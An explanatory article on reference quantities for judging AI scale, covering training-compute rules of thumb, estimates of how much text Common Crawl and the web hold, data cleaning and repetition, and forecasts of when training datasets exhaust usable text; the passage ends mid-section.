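# Reference quantities for comparing AI data, compute and cost over time

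## What reference quantities are and how AI scale is measured

A reference quantity, which some forecasters call an anchor, is a known amount that they compare with the scale of an AI model. Examples are the number of words in a web archive and the amount of computation that $1 billion buys. Developers measure the scale of their models in numbers with twenty or more zeros, and hardly anyone can tell whether such a number is large without a familiar amount to compare it with.

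A good example is Lukas Finnveden's 2020 post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. OpenAI had just introduced GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns to predict text). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, had reported how eight sizes of it scored on benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension. Finnveden wanted to know how far the scores would climb if developers went on building larger models of the same kind. The resulting chart had scores on the vertical axis and scale on the horizontal one, with dashed lines where scale would pass a milestone:

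- the compute that went into GPT-3 itself;
- Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, which held a little under 10¹² (one trillion) words according to Brown and colleagues;
- the compute that $1 billion bought, 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, on Finnveden's estimate of 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar;
- the model size at which reading or writing one word would cost one cent, extrapolated from what OpenAI charged for GPT-3.

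Other lines marked brain-based estimates, such as the roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses in a human brain and Ajeya Cotra's figures for the size and training of an AI that could transform society. Finnveden put words, dollars and operations on one axis using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. Finnveden's 2023 page for the series lists two later updates, which added Google's PaLM models and OpenAI's GPT-4.

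The lines helped Finnveden interpret the chart. Near-perfect benchmark scores seemed to require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. That factor is hard to judge on its own, but at 2020 prices it came to about $1 billion, which was within a factor of ten of everything investors had put into OpenAI and about a thirtieth of Google's annual spending on research and development. A large company could therefore afford it. Finnveden's more cautious estimate, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times GPT-3's compute, came to between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and it was much less obvious that a company could afford that. The one-cent line allows a similar comparison with wages, since an employer pays roughly a cent per word to someone on $10 an hour who reads or writes 15 words a minute.

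Some experimental evidence suggests that such comparisons help. Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, ran three randomised online experiments with over 3,200 people and added short comparison sentences to figures from news articles. Readers who saw these sentences were better at recalling the figures, estimating figures they had not read, and noticing when a figure had been altered. Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018), in *To Put That in Perspective*, found that the benefit lasted six weeks. They also note that numbers are hardest to understand when they are very large or very small, or come in unfamiliar units, and both are true of AI compute figures. But comparing 695,000 square kilometers to the size of Texas is very different from putting 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations in perspective, so it is only a reasonable guess that the benefit extends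 to AI compute.

### Words, tokens and bytes

Text is commonly measured in bytes, words or tokens. Bytes measure how much storage the text takes up. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes and generates. A short common word is usually one token, while a long or rare word is split into several. A program called a tokenizer does the splitting, and different models use different tokenizers.

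*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the size of one collection of web pages as 96 gigabytes, 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens. That is about 5.9 bytes per word, 4.2 bytes per token and 1.4 tokens per word. Finnveden also used 1.4 tokens per word. Newer tokenizers can use about 1.25 tokens per English word, so conversions between words and tokens are accurate only to within 10 or 15 percent. For Common Crawl, this means that 10¹² words are between 1.25 and 1.4 trillion tokens. That difference is barely visible on a chart that spans many powers of ten, but confusing bytes with words produces an error of nearly a factor of six.

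### Parameters, training and inference

A language model is a very large formula, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in it. GPT-3 has about 175 billion. Training sets these numbers. The model predicts the next token of some text, and a program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. Inference is running the trained model to read or write text, without changing its parameters.

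Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they have two parameter counts: the total and the number active for any given token. *UberWeb* (2026) lists one such model, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. Compute estimates for these models should use the active count.

### FLOP and FLOP per second

Compute is a count of arithmetic. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a speed, and it describes a chip. The two relate as distance relates to speed:

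total FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers can estimate the compute used for their models, because some legal duties depend on it. One worked example covers a language model with 1 billion parameters whose developer reported 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. With a peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, the estimate is 370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

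People often confuse total operations with operations per second, partly because "FLOPs" can stand for either. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), defines training compute as a number of "floating point operations per second" and gives the Commission's threshold as 10²³. One H100 at half its peak speed would perform a total of 10²³ operations in a little over six years, whereas performing 10²³ operations per second would take about 100 million H100s at peak speed. Older papers also use the petaflop/s-day, which looks like a speed but is a total. It equals 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Brown and colleagues put GPT-3's training compute at 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

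### Two rules of thumb

Outsiders seldom know how many chips a developer used or for how long. They more often know how many parameters a model has and how many tokens its developer trained it on, and from these two numbers they can estimate the compute directly:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes two operations, because it multiplies one number and the model adds the result to a running sum. Training needs this forward pass and also a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. The backward pass calculates how the error depends on the parameters and how it depends on the intermediate values inside the model. Each of these calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about four operations per parameter, for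 a total of about six per parameter for each training token.

Another of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Training it took about 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² = 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Generating one token takes about 2 × 3.8 × 10⁹ = 7.6 × 10⁹ FLOP, so an answer of 500 words, or about 700 tokens, takes about 5.3 × 10¹² FLOP. For GPT-3, with 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the same training rule gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches the figure in Brown and colleagues' table. Training takes three times as much compute per token as running the model, so a model has to process three times as many tokens as it trained on before running it has used as much compute as training did.

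Kaplan and colleagues set out both rules in January 2020, and researchers still use them. *UberWeb* calls the training rule the standard approximation, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), which compares methods of fitting scaling laws, uses the same factor of 6 in its estimates. The rules are wrong in three cases.

One measure of AI scale is the parameter count, which is also used to estimate training compute. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so at about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, its training compute was about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would make the estimate 31 times too high.

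The rules also underestimate compute for long inputs, because they leave out the compute models use to relate each token to the earlier ones. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the omitted compute, as a fraction of the rest, is the input length in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width (the number of values it carries for each token from layer to layer). GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 and reads at most 2,048 tokens, so the omission is at most about 1.4 percent. A model of the same shape that read a million tokens at once would use nearly seven times as much compute on this part as on the rest, unless its designers had found a more efficient method. The Commission's guidelines misstate the condition for ignoring this term by comparing the input length with the number of parameters instead of the width. A model with a billion parameters would pass that test even with a million-token input,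 so the test doesn't show when the omission is large.

The third is what counts as training. The Commission includes the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic training text, even if the developer discards the text, but excludes failed experiments and safety tests. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule covers only the model's own passes over its training data. A difference like this may explain an oddity in the Commission's 1-billion-parameter example. Under the rule, that model would need more than 100 trillion training tokens to reach 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's rounded figure. That is three times the largest dataset in the other examples. Either the chips ran far below half of their peak speed or the reported hours included other work. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30 percent, which is realistic when the inputs are known, but the error can be much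 larger when one of them is assumed, like the 50 percent utilisation here.

### Orders of magnitude and logarithmic axes

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The base-10 logarithm of a number gives its size in orders of magnitude. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, and that of 2.4 × 10²⁶ is about 26.4. GPT-3's training compute and the $1 billion line on Finnveden's chart differ by a factor of 764, or 2.9 orders of magnitude.

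This gap is hard to draw on a linear axis. If the $1 billion line were one metre from zero, GPT-3 would be 1.3 millimetres from zero, and the smaller models would be too close to zero to tell apart. A logarithmic axis gives every factor of ten the same width, so all of them fit. Anything that grows by a constant factor each year also forms a straight line on this axis when plotted against time.

A logarithmic scale makes large differences look small. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) found in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* that people understood figures for COVID-19 deaths less accurately on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one. This is a good reason to print familiar amounts along a logarithmic axis, as Finnveden did with training costs and costs per word.

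### Dating a crossing

If a quantity grows by a constant factor each year, the time it takes to reach a target is

years = log(target ÷ present value) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The numerator is the distance left to the target, in orders of magnitude, and the denominator is the distance covered each year. Suppose a company's largest training run uses 10²⁴ FLOP, this figure grows fourfold each year, and the target is 10²⁶ FLOP. The distance is 2 orders of magnitude and the yearly progress is log₁₀ 4 ≈ 0.60, so reaching the target takes 2 / 0.60 ≈ 3.3 years. The same formula works for a falling quantity, such as a price, because the growth factor is below 1 and both logarithms are negative.

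An error in the growth rate can change the projected date much more than an error in the target. If the true target is twice as high, the date is only six months later. If growth is threefold a year instead of fourfold, the date is nearly a year later, and the delay is longer for more distant targets. So an approximate reference quantity is often good enough, but the growth rate needs the most careful estimate. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six.

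Some targets also change over time. The compute used to train GPT-3 is fixed, as is the number of synapses in a brain, though estimates of it might change. But Common Crawl keeps adding pages, and $1 billion buys more compute as chips get cheaper. Cheaper compute also moves the one-cent line, because a larger model can then produce a word for a cent. For a moving target, the growth factor in the formula is the model's growth divided by the target's. If the target in the example above grew by a factor of 1.3 a year, which is close to Cotra's 2020 guess for the compute a dollar buys, the effective growth factor would be 4 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1, and the crossing would come after 4.1 years instead of 3.3. If the target grew as fast as the training runs, they would never reach it.

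Comparisons therefore depend on which version of a line is used. In September 2026 Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is twice the compute $1 billion bought in 2020. Finnveden's line uses 2020 prices, so the run did not necessarily cost $2 billion, or even $1 billion.

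## Counting the words in a web corpus

Researchers usually estimate the number of words in a web archive from the number of pages in it. The calculation has two steps:

tokens = pages × bytes of plain text per page × tokens per byte

words = tokens × words per token

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) gives values for the other inputs. The average page in Common Crawl held about 6,100 bytes of plain text (the page without its layout code) in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021. The paper uses 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token. At 1.25 tokens per English word, a token is about 0.8 words.

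Common Crawl releases a new crawl about once a month. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, report that the August crawl collected 2.14 billion pages in two weeks. At 7,000 bytes per page, that comes to:

2.14 × 10⁹ pages × 7,000 bytes ≈ 1.5 × 10¹³ bytes

1.5 × 10¹³ bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 3.7 × 10¹² tokens

3.7 × 10¹² tokens × 0.8 words per token ≈ 3.0 × 10¹² words

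At 8,200 bytes per page, one month's crawl holds roughly 4.4 trillion tokens, or 3.5 trillion words. That is about as much text as all of Google Books held in 2019, if its 40 million titles averaged 90,000 words, as Finnveden guesses in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*.

The estimate may be somewhat low because the text on an average page grew by 2 to 4 percent a year after 2013. If that growth continued after 2021, an average page now holds 9,000 to 10,000 bytes and the August crawl holds about 5 trillion tokens. The number of bytes per token is a larger source of uncertainty. Villalobos and colleagues give it a 95 percent range of 2 to 5, which puts the August crawl between 3 and 9 trillion tokens. Crawls also differ in size. Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) lists 2.61 billion pages, and Common Crawl gives 2.2 billion for November 2026.

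### What the 2020 figure counted

Even the lowest of these estimates is more than twice the figure in Finnveden's chart for the entire archive in 2020, a little under a trillion words. Individual crawls have not grown since then. The revised version of *CCAligned* (2019), which describes a collection of matching pages in different languages, used 68 crawls from 2013 to 2020. Those crawls held 169.4 billion documents, or about 2.5 billion each, which is more than the August 2026 crawl held. Keeping one document per web address left 29.6 billion. At 7,000 bytes each, these would hold about 52 trillion tokens, or 41 trillion words. The chart's 2020 figure was therefore too low for the whole archive by a factor of about 40.

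Finnveden took the trillion-word figure from Brown and colleagues, but two other figures in their account of GPT-3's training data don't match it. They downloaded text from 41 monthly crawls between 2016 and 2019, which came to 45 terabytes of compressed plain text. Filtering reduced it to 570 gigabytes, which they give as about 400 billion tokens. The 570 gigabytes must also be a compressed size, because 400 billion tokens of English take up about 1.7 terabytes, roughly three times as much. If the unfiltered text compressed equally well, it held about 32 trillion tokens, or 23 trillion words at GPT-3's 1.4 tokens per word, which is more than twenty times the trillion-word figure. The filtered text held about 0.3 trillion words, less than a third of that figure.

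For the trillion words, Brown and colleagues cite *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced C4, a dataset built from the April 2019 Common Crawl. An average monthly crawl of that period held 3.5 to 4 trillion words by the page-based estimate. A little under half of the pages were in English, so a month's raw text held 1.5 to 2 trillion words of English. Most of the crawled text was not natural language, so C4's filters removed, among other things, pages with fewer than five sentences and lines with fewer than three words. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), which describes a more recent dataset, gives the size of C4 as 160 billion tokens, or about 0.13 trillion words. A trillion words is between the raw and filtered amounts, so the line on Finnveden's chart most likely marked about one month of English text, partway through cleaning.

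Even the 45 terabytes held only part of the text of 41 crawls. Common Crawl's plain-text files for October 2025 and August 2026 take up about 3,000 bytes per page when compressed. At that rate, 41 crawls of 2.5 billion pages would fill about 300 terabytes. Brown and colleagues must have downloaded only part of each crawl or discarded much of the text beforehand.

### How much text is on the web

Villalobos and colleagues estimate three stocks of text, in trillions of tokens. These estimates don't account for text quality or repetition in training.

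| Stock | Median | 95% interval | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 | Unique web addresses in the archive |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 | Pages in Google's index |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 | Yearly uploads by internet users |

The first row can be reproduced from Common Crawl's 75 billion unique addresses. At 7,000 bytes per address and 4 bytes per token, they hold about 131 trillion tokens. Using 5 bytes per token gives 105 trillion and using 2 gives 262 trillion, so nearly all of the interval comes from the choice of bytes per token. The October 2025 and August 2026 crawls each added 0.7 billion or more addresses that Common Crawl had never visited. If the other crawls since early 2024 added as many, the archive reached roughly 95 billion addresses and 165 trillion tokens by November 2026, about three times its size in 2020. The new addresses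 in the August crawl hold 1.2 to 1.4 trillion tokens, so Common Crawl now adds about as much new text each month as Finnveden's chart gave for the whole archive.

Villalobos and colleagues measured the indexed web, the pages that search engines list, by estimating the size of Google's index. They chose 100 words, some common and some rare, and measured how often each occurs in RefinedWeb, a cleaned dataset of web pages. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appeared on 1 percent of the pages in the sample and Google reported 2.5 billion results, the index would hold about 250 billion pages. Each word gives a different estimate, and the median was 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Shepard's *Google's index size revealed* (2024), which they cite, gives 400 billion documents, which is within that interval.

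This method depends on result counts that Google doesn't explain. Villalobos and colleagues used the counts Google gives to programmers, which are about twice those on its search page. Using the search page's counts would have roughly halved the estimated size of the index. The mix of languages could instead make the estimate too low. About 45 percent of pages in Common Crawl are in English, but another survey found that only about 20 percent of web content is. If the lower share is right, the estimate should be up to 2.25 times higher.

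Multiplying 250 billion pages by 7,000 bytes per page and dividing by 4 bytes per token gives about 440 trillion tokens, less than the 510 trillion in the table. The table gives the median of a simulation that draws each input from a distribution, which probably explains the gap. For example, a log-normal distribution with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 5 bytes per token has a median near 3.2, not 4.

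Finnveden had also tried to estimate how much text lay beyond Common Crawl. Common Crawl reported petabytes of data and Google well over 100 petabytes, so Finnveden guessed that Google might have 10 to 100 times as many words. Villalobos and colleagues' figures imply a ratio of only about four. But Finnveden applied the higher ratio to a trillion words, and the resulting 10 to 100 trillion words was still well below Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate of roughly 400 trillion.

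The whole web includes text that search engines cannot reach, such as posts that only logged-in users can read. Villalobos and colleagues use statistics on large platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. To estimate the total, they assume that the average user writes the same amount every year, scale the 2024 figure by the number of internet users in each earlier year, and add up the years. This gives 1,900 to 5,200 trillion tokens, about ten times the 2024 uploads at both ends of the range. The range therefore seems to reflect only the uncertainty about 2024 and to leave out the assumption of constant output per user, which is hard to check. The sum also does not subtract deleted text, although studies they cite found that 2 to 16 percent of links break each year.

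The estimate for the whole web has a narrower interval than the estimate for the indexed web, even though it is less reliable. A separate calculation in the same paper shows how much the platform statistics can disagree. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the total text on the web by dividing the text on each of four platforms by that platform's share of web traffic. Facebook's figures gave 3,000 trillion tokens and Reddit's gave 140 trillion.

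### From raw pages to clean text

Developers clean the raw text before training on it, which changes the word count far more than any uncertainty about page length does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of this process for a family of open models, starting with 104 crawls from mid-2013 to the end of 2024.

| Stage | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from all crawls | 252.6 |
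| After rule-based filters and a check for English | 38.7 |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 |

Length filters made the largest cut in the first round, removing 103 billion very short or very long documents, about 40 percent of the total. Another 57 billion had too many symbols or too few letters, and 32 billion repeated themselves too much. The check for English removed only 6 billion, even though more than half of the pages in Common Crawl are in other languages. Ettinger and colleagues ran this check late because it is slow, and the earlier filters had probably discarded most of those pages already. The number of documents removed at one stage therefore depends on the order of the stages, so it is a poor measure of, for example, how much of the web is in English.

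Exact copies made up two thirds of the remaining documents, as one would expect of an archive that visits many of the same pages month after month. Ettinger and colleagues first removed copies within each crawl, which were 24 percent of these documents, and then copies across all the crawls, which were another 43 percent. To find near-copies, such as an article that appears on two sites with different headers, they grouped documents that had about 80 percent of their short token sequences in common. They kept the most recent document from each group. Finally, they cut passages of 500 bytes or more that occurred repeatedly in the documents that were left, which removed 14 percent of the text but hardly any whole documents.

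This left 36.5 trillion bytes, or 8.14 trillion tokens. Fewer than 4 percent of the documents remained, and they average about 840 tokens each, compared with the 1,750 assumed in the page-based estimate (7,000 bytes at 4 bytes per token). That estimate gives 440 trillion tokens for all 252.6 billion documents, so only about 2 percent of the raw tokens remained.

Other developers get different totals from the same archive. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* describes a Common Crawl dataset, also without duplicates, that has 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens, three times as many tokens as in *Olmo 3*. A present-day counterpart to Finnveden's line could be about 6.5 trillion words, counting the cleaned English text in *Olmo 3*, or about 130 trillion, counting all the text in the archive with one copy per address. The smaller figure is the better comparison for a training dataset, because developers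 count training tokens after cleaning.

### The choice of text extractor

All these counts also depend on the program that separates a page's text from its HTML, the code in which web pages are written. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) tried two methods on the Portuguese pages in Common Crawl. Keeping all the text in the HTML gave about 100 billion tokens per crawl. Trafilatura, which tries to keep only the main content, gave 45 billion. Removing near-copies within each crawl then cut the number of pages by 40 percent.

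These results allow a rough check on the page-based estimate. Portuguese makes up about 2 percent of the pages in a crawl, so 100 billion Portuguese tokens correspond to about 5 trillion tokens in all languages, close to the estimate for August 2026. With Trafilatura, the total would be a little over 2 trillion. The 7,000 bytes per page evidently include much text from menus, footers and other parts that a reader would skip.

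The extractor also affects which pages pass the later filters. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three extractors on the same pages and then applied the same filters to each output. Resiliparse yielded 193 billion tokens, Trafilatura 135 billion and jusText 124 billion. Only 39 percent of the pages that passed the filters did so under more than one extractor. The extractors treat parts of a page differently (jusText generally drops tables, for example), so a filter can accept one version of a page and reject another.

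Li and colleagues combined the surviving pages from all three extractors and got 283 billion tokens, or 265 billion after removing more duplicates. That is still 37 percent more than resiliparse alone, and models trained on the combined data did about as well on standard benchmarks. A dataset made with one extractor therefore doesn't show how much usable text the archive contains, because its filters rejected some pages that would have passed with a different extractor.

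### Errors to check for

Most large errors in published word counts come from using the wrong input. The August 2026 crawl shows how large they can be.

- Counting captures as pages. A capture is one visit to one address, and Common Crawl classes each as new, a revisit, or a duplicate within the same crawl. In August 2026 only about a third of the captures were of new addresses. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the size of the archive as over 300 billion web pages, but these are captures, and the page-based formula would turn them into 525 trillion tokens, about three times the estimate for unique addresses. Different addresses can also hold the same text. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a dataset of German academic websites, started from 1.88 billion captures. They yielded 786 million documents of useful length but only 111 million different texts.

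- Counting HTML as text. The August crawl takes up 360 tebibytes uncompressed (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes), or 185,000 bytes per page. Nearly all of this is code. Dividing it by 4 bytes per token would give 99 trillion tokens, about 25 times too many.

- Using compressed sizes. The plain-text files for August come to 5.84 tebibytes, which at 4 bytes per token would be only 1.6 trillion tokens. But these files are compressed. If they expand by a factor of three, as GPT-3's training text did, the result is 4.8 trillion tokens, which fits the page-based estimate. Common Crawl also gives a total size of more than 10 petabytes for its archive. That is about what its compressed HTML files would add up to, so the figure can't be converted to words without correcting for both the code and the compression.

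- Using one tokenizer's English figures for every language. Villalobos and colleagues found that GPT-4's tokenizer averages 4.4 characters per token on English web pages, 3.8 on computer code and 2.1 on modern Chinese poetry. The tokenizer of another model, Command R+, averages 3.2 on the same poetry and so produces about a third fewer tokens. On English books, the two differ by only about 3 percent. Villalobos and colleagues also treat characters and bytes as the same thing. That is nearly true of English, but a Chinese character usually takes up three bytes, so confusing the units can change a count by a factor of three. For languages written without spaces, even the number of words depends on where one decides that a word ends.

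- Converting between words and tokens in the wrong direction. In their estimate for messaging apps, Villalobos and colleagues turn an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens. They multiplied by 0.8 when they should have divided, which gives 7.1 tokens. Their figure of 165 trillion tokens a year for Meta's apps should therefore be about 260 trillion.

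## How much text is usable and when training datasets reach it

Much of the text on the web is too poor to train on, but developers can use the good part more than once. Villalobos and colleagues adjust their count for both facts and call the result the effective stock. They put it at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The calculation starts from their median of 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web:

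effective stock = raw stock × share good enough to train on × multiplier for repeated passes

The paper puts the share at 10 to 40 percent and the multiplier at 3 to 5. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are 20 percent and 3.9, which gives 510 × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens. The paper also uses 400 trillion for the stock around 2028, when models would use all of it. Its model allows for web growth of up to 10 percent a year, which may explain part of the difference from 300 trillion.

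Most of the uncertainty comes from the size of the web. If the three inputs are independent and log-normal, the 90 percent interval is close to the published one, running from about 80 to 1,100 trillion around a median of 300 trillion. If the size of the web were known exactly, the interval would extend less than a factor of two on either side of the median.

### The share worth keeping

Villalobos and colleagues base the 10 to 40 percent range on two filtering studies. In one, the RefinedWeb team removed about 30 percent of their web text with quality filters, and models trained on the rest did better than models trained on hand-picked collections. In the other, researchers cut Common Crawl to a fifth of its size with ordinary filters, then ranked what was left by quality. Their models did best when trained on the top half, which was 10 percent of the original.

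Villalobos and colleagues apply the range to deduplicated text, but the 10 percent is a share of the raw crawl. The two studies kept roughly 70 and 50 percent of the deduplicated text, so the range is a judgement rather than a measurement.

A rough check against the cleaned datasets that developers have since published suggests that 10 to 40 percent is about right, at least for English. About 45 percent of Common Crawl's 131 trillion tokens, or 59 trillion, should be English. The 8.14 trillion tokens of cleaned English in *Olmo 3* are 14 percent of that. The 24 trillion tokens in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* are 18 percent of the tokens in all languages, or 41 percent of the English tokens if all 24 trillion are English.

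### What repeated text is worth

The multiplier comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which describes training runs with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens. The experimenters varied how many times a model saw the same text. In the journal version, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) report that, for a fixed amount of compute, up to four passes gave almost the same loss (prediction error) as fresh text. After that, each extra pass helped less. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

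effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, and sixteen passes are equivalent to one pass over 10.5 times as much. This multiplier cannot exceed 16, however many passes are made. Villalobos and colleagues capped it at 5 because getting close to 16 would take far more passes than the one to four that developers typically use. Under the formula, a multiplier of 3 to 5 requires roughly three to six passes.

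The formula fails for large numbers of passes because it implies that another pass never does harm. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, and after enough passes the loss began to rise. The models were overfitting, which means learning the particular training text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen this but left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit.

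Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, proposed a formula that allows for overfitting. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes. Their formula counts repeated tokens as fresh and then adds a penalty to the loss. In its simplest version, the penalty is

extra loss = P × R × N ÷ U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. Larger models therefore overfit sooner. In the fuller version, the damage also grows faster than the number of passes.

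They tested this by using each formula to choose the best model size and number of passes over the data, given 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and 500 million unique tokens. The older formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When they trained both models, theirs reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the other. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

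This is only weak evidence against the multiplier of 3 to 5. The winning model had 4.4 parameters per unique token. If a developer instead made four passes over the usable web and followed the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the model would have 0.2 parameters per unique token. R × N ÷ U would then be 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 2 × 4.4 = 8.8 for the winning model. The penalty at web scale should therefore be much smaller, although the gain from more data is also smaller there. Nobody has published a test at that scale.

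Other experiments suggest that the multiplier could be higher. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay, which discourages overfitting by pulling parameters towards zero. They combined this with averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, the combination would need 5.17 times less data to match the standard recipe, which already included repeated passes. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduced their penalty constant by about 70 percent. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second training signal, in which the model predicts the next token with some of the earlier tokens hidden. Adding this to strong weight decay had about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

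These results are promising, but the experiments are very small. Kim and colleagues' main dataset has 200 million tokens, which makes it 160,000 times smaller than the largest datasets developers now use. They extrapolate that the savings will persist in larger datasets. If a fivefold saving held for the whole web, it would delay the web's full use by one to four years at the growth rates discussed below.

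The share and the multiplier also depend on each other. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which repeated training on filtered text, with properly tuned weight decay, beat training on the unfiltered collection, which was ten times larger. In the filtering study behind the 10 percent figure, using the lower-ranked half of the text was no better than repeating the top half. A developer can therefore keep less text and repeat it more. The highest combination, 40 percent of the web repeated until it is worth five times as much, is hard to believe without better training methods.

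### Two models of demand

To estimate when training datasets would reach the amount of usable text, Villalobos and colleagues also had to project how fast the datasets would grow. They used two models, weighted equally.

The first extends the historical trend. They fitted a line to the dataset sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found growth of 2.4 times a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 3.0. The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. At 2.4 times a year, reaching 300 trillion takes

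log(300 ÷ 10) ÷ log(2.4) ≈ 3.9 years

which leads to 2028.

The second derives dataset size from compute. It assumes that developers train compute-optimally, which means choosing the parameters and tokens that give the lowest loss for the compute they spend. The 2022 Chinchilla study put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. Since training compute C is 6 × parameters × tokens, and parameters are D ÷ 20, the dataset size D is

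D = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

Data therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times as much data. The growth this model projects closely follows the historical trend until about 2030, then slows because the underlying compute forecast accounts for limits on spending and hardware.

Combining the two, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that a single training run would use the whole effective stock in 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal run on that much text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

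However, developers often overtrain their models, using fewer parameters and more tokens than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Overtraining by 5x means using 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20. For the same training compute, this takes √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much data, and overtraining by 100x takes ten times as much. In the forecast, 5x overtraining brings the date when training datasets use all the available text forward to 2027, and 100x brings it forward to 2025.

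These two levels come from a simplified economic model of a developer that divides a fixed compute budget between training and inference to maximise profit. Demand rises with the AI model's quality and falls with its price. When customers barely react to price, the most profitable AI model is close to compute-optimal. When they are more sensitive to price, 5x overtraining is most profitable. If they also care more about quality, the most profitable level at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is around 100x. Nobody knows the true sensitivities, so the analysis shows that heavy overtraining can be rational but not how much to expect.

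After using all the usable text, developers could still make progress by holding the data at 300 trillion tokens and adding parameters. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would bring the same gains as up to a hundredfold increase in ordinary compute-optimal scaling, but would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They expect progress to continue, but at a slowing pace, for three to six years before it plateaus.

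### Why the 2022 version said 2024

The paper's first version, from 2022, forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. It estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that high-quality data was an even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Curated text is scarce, so it limited the total.

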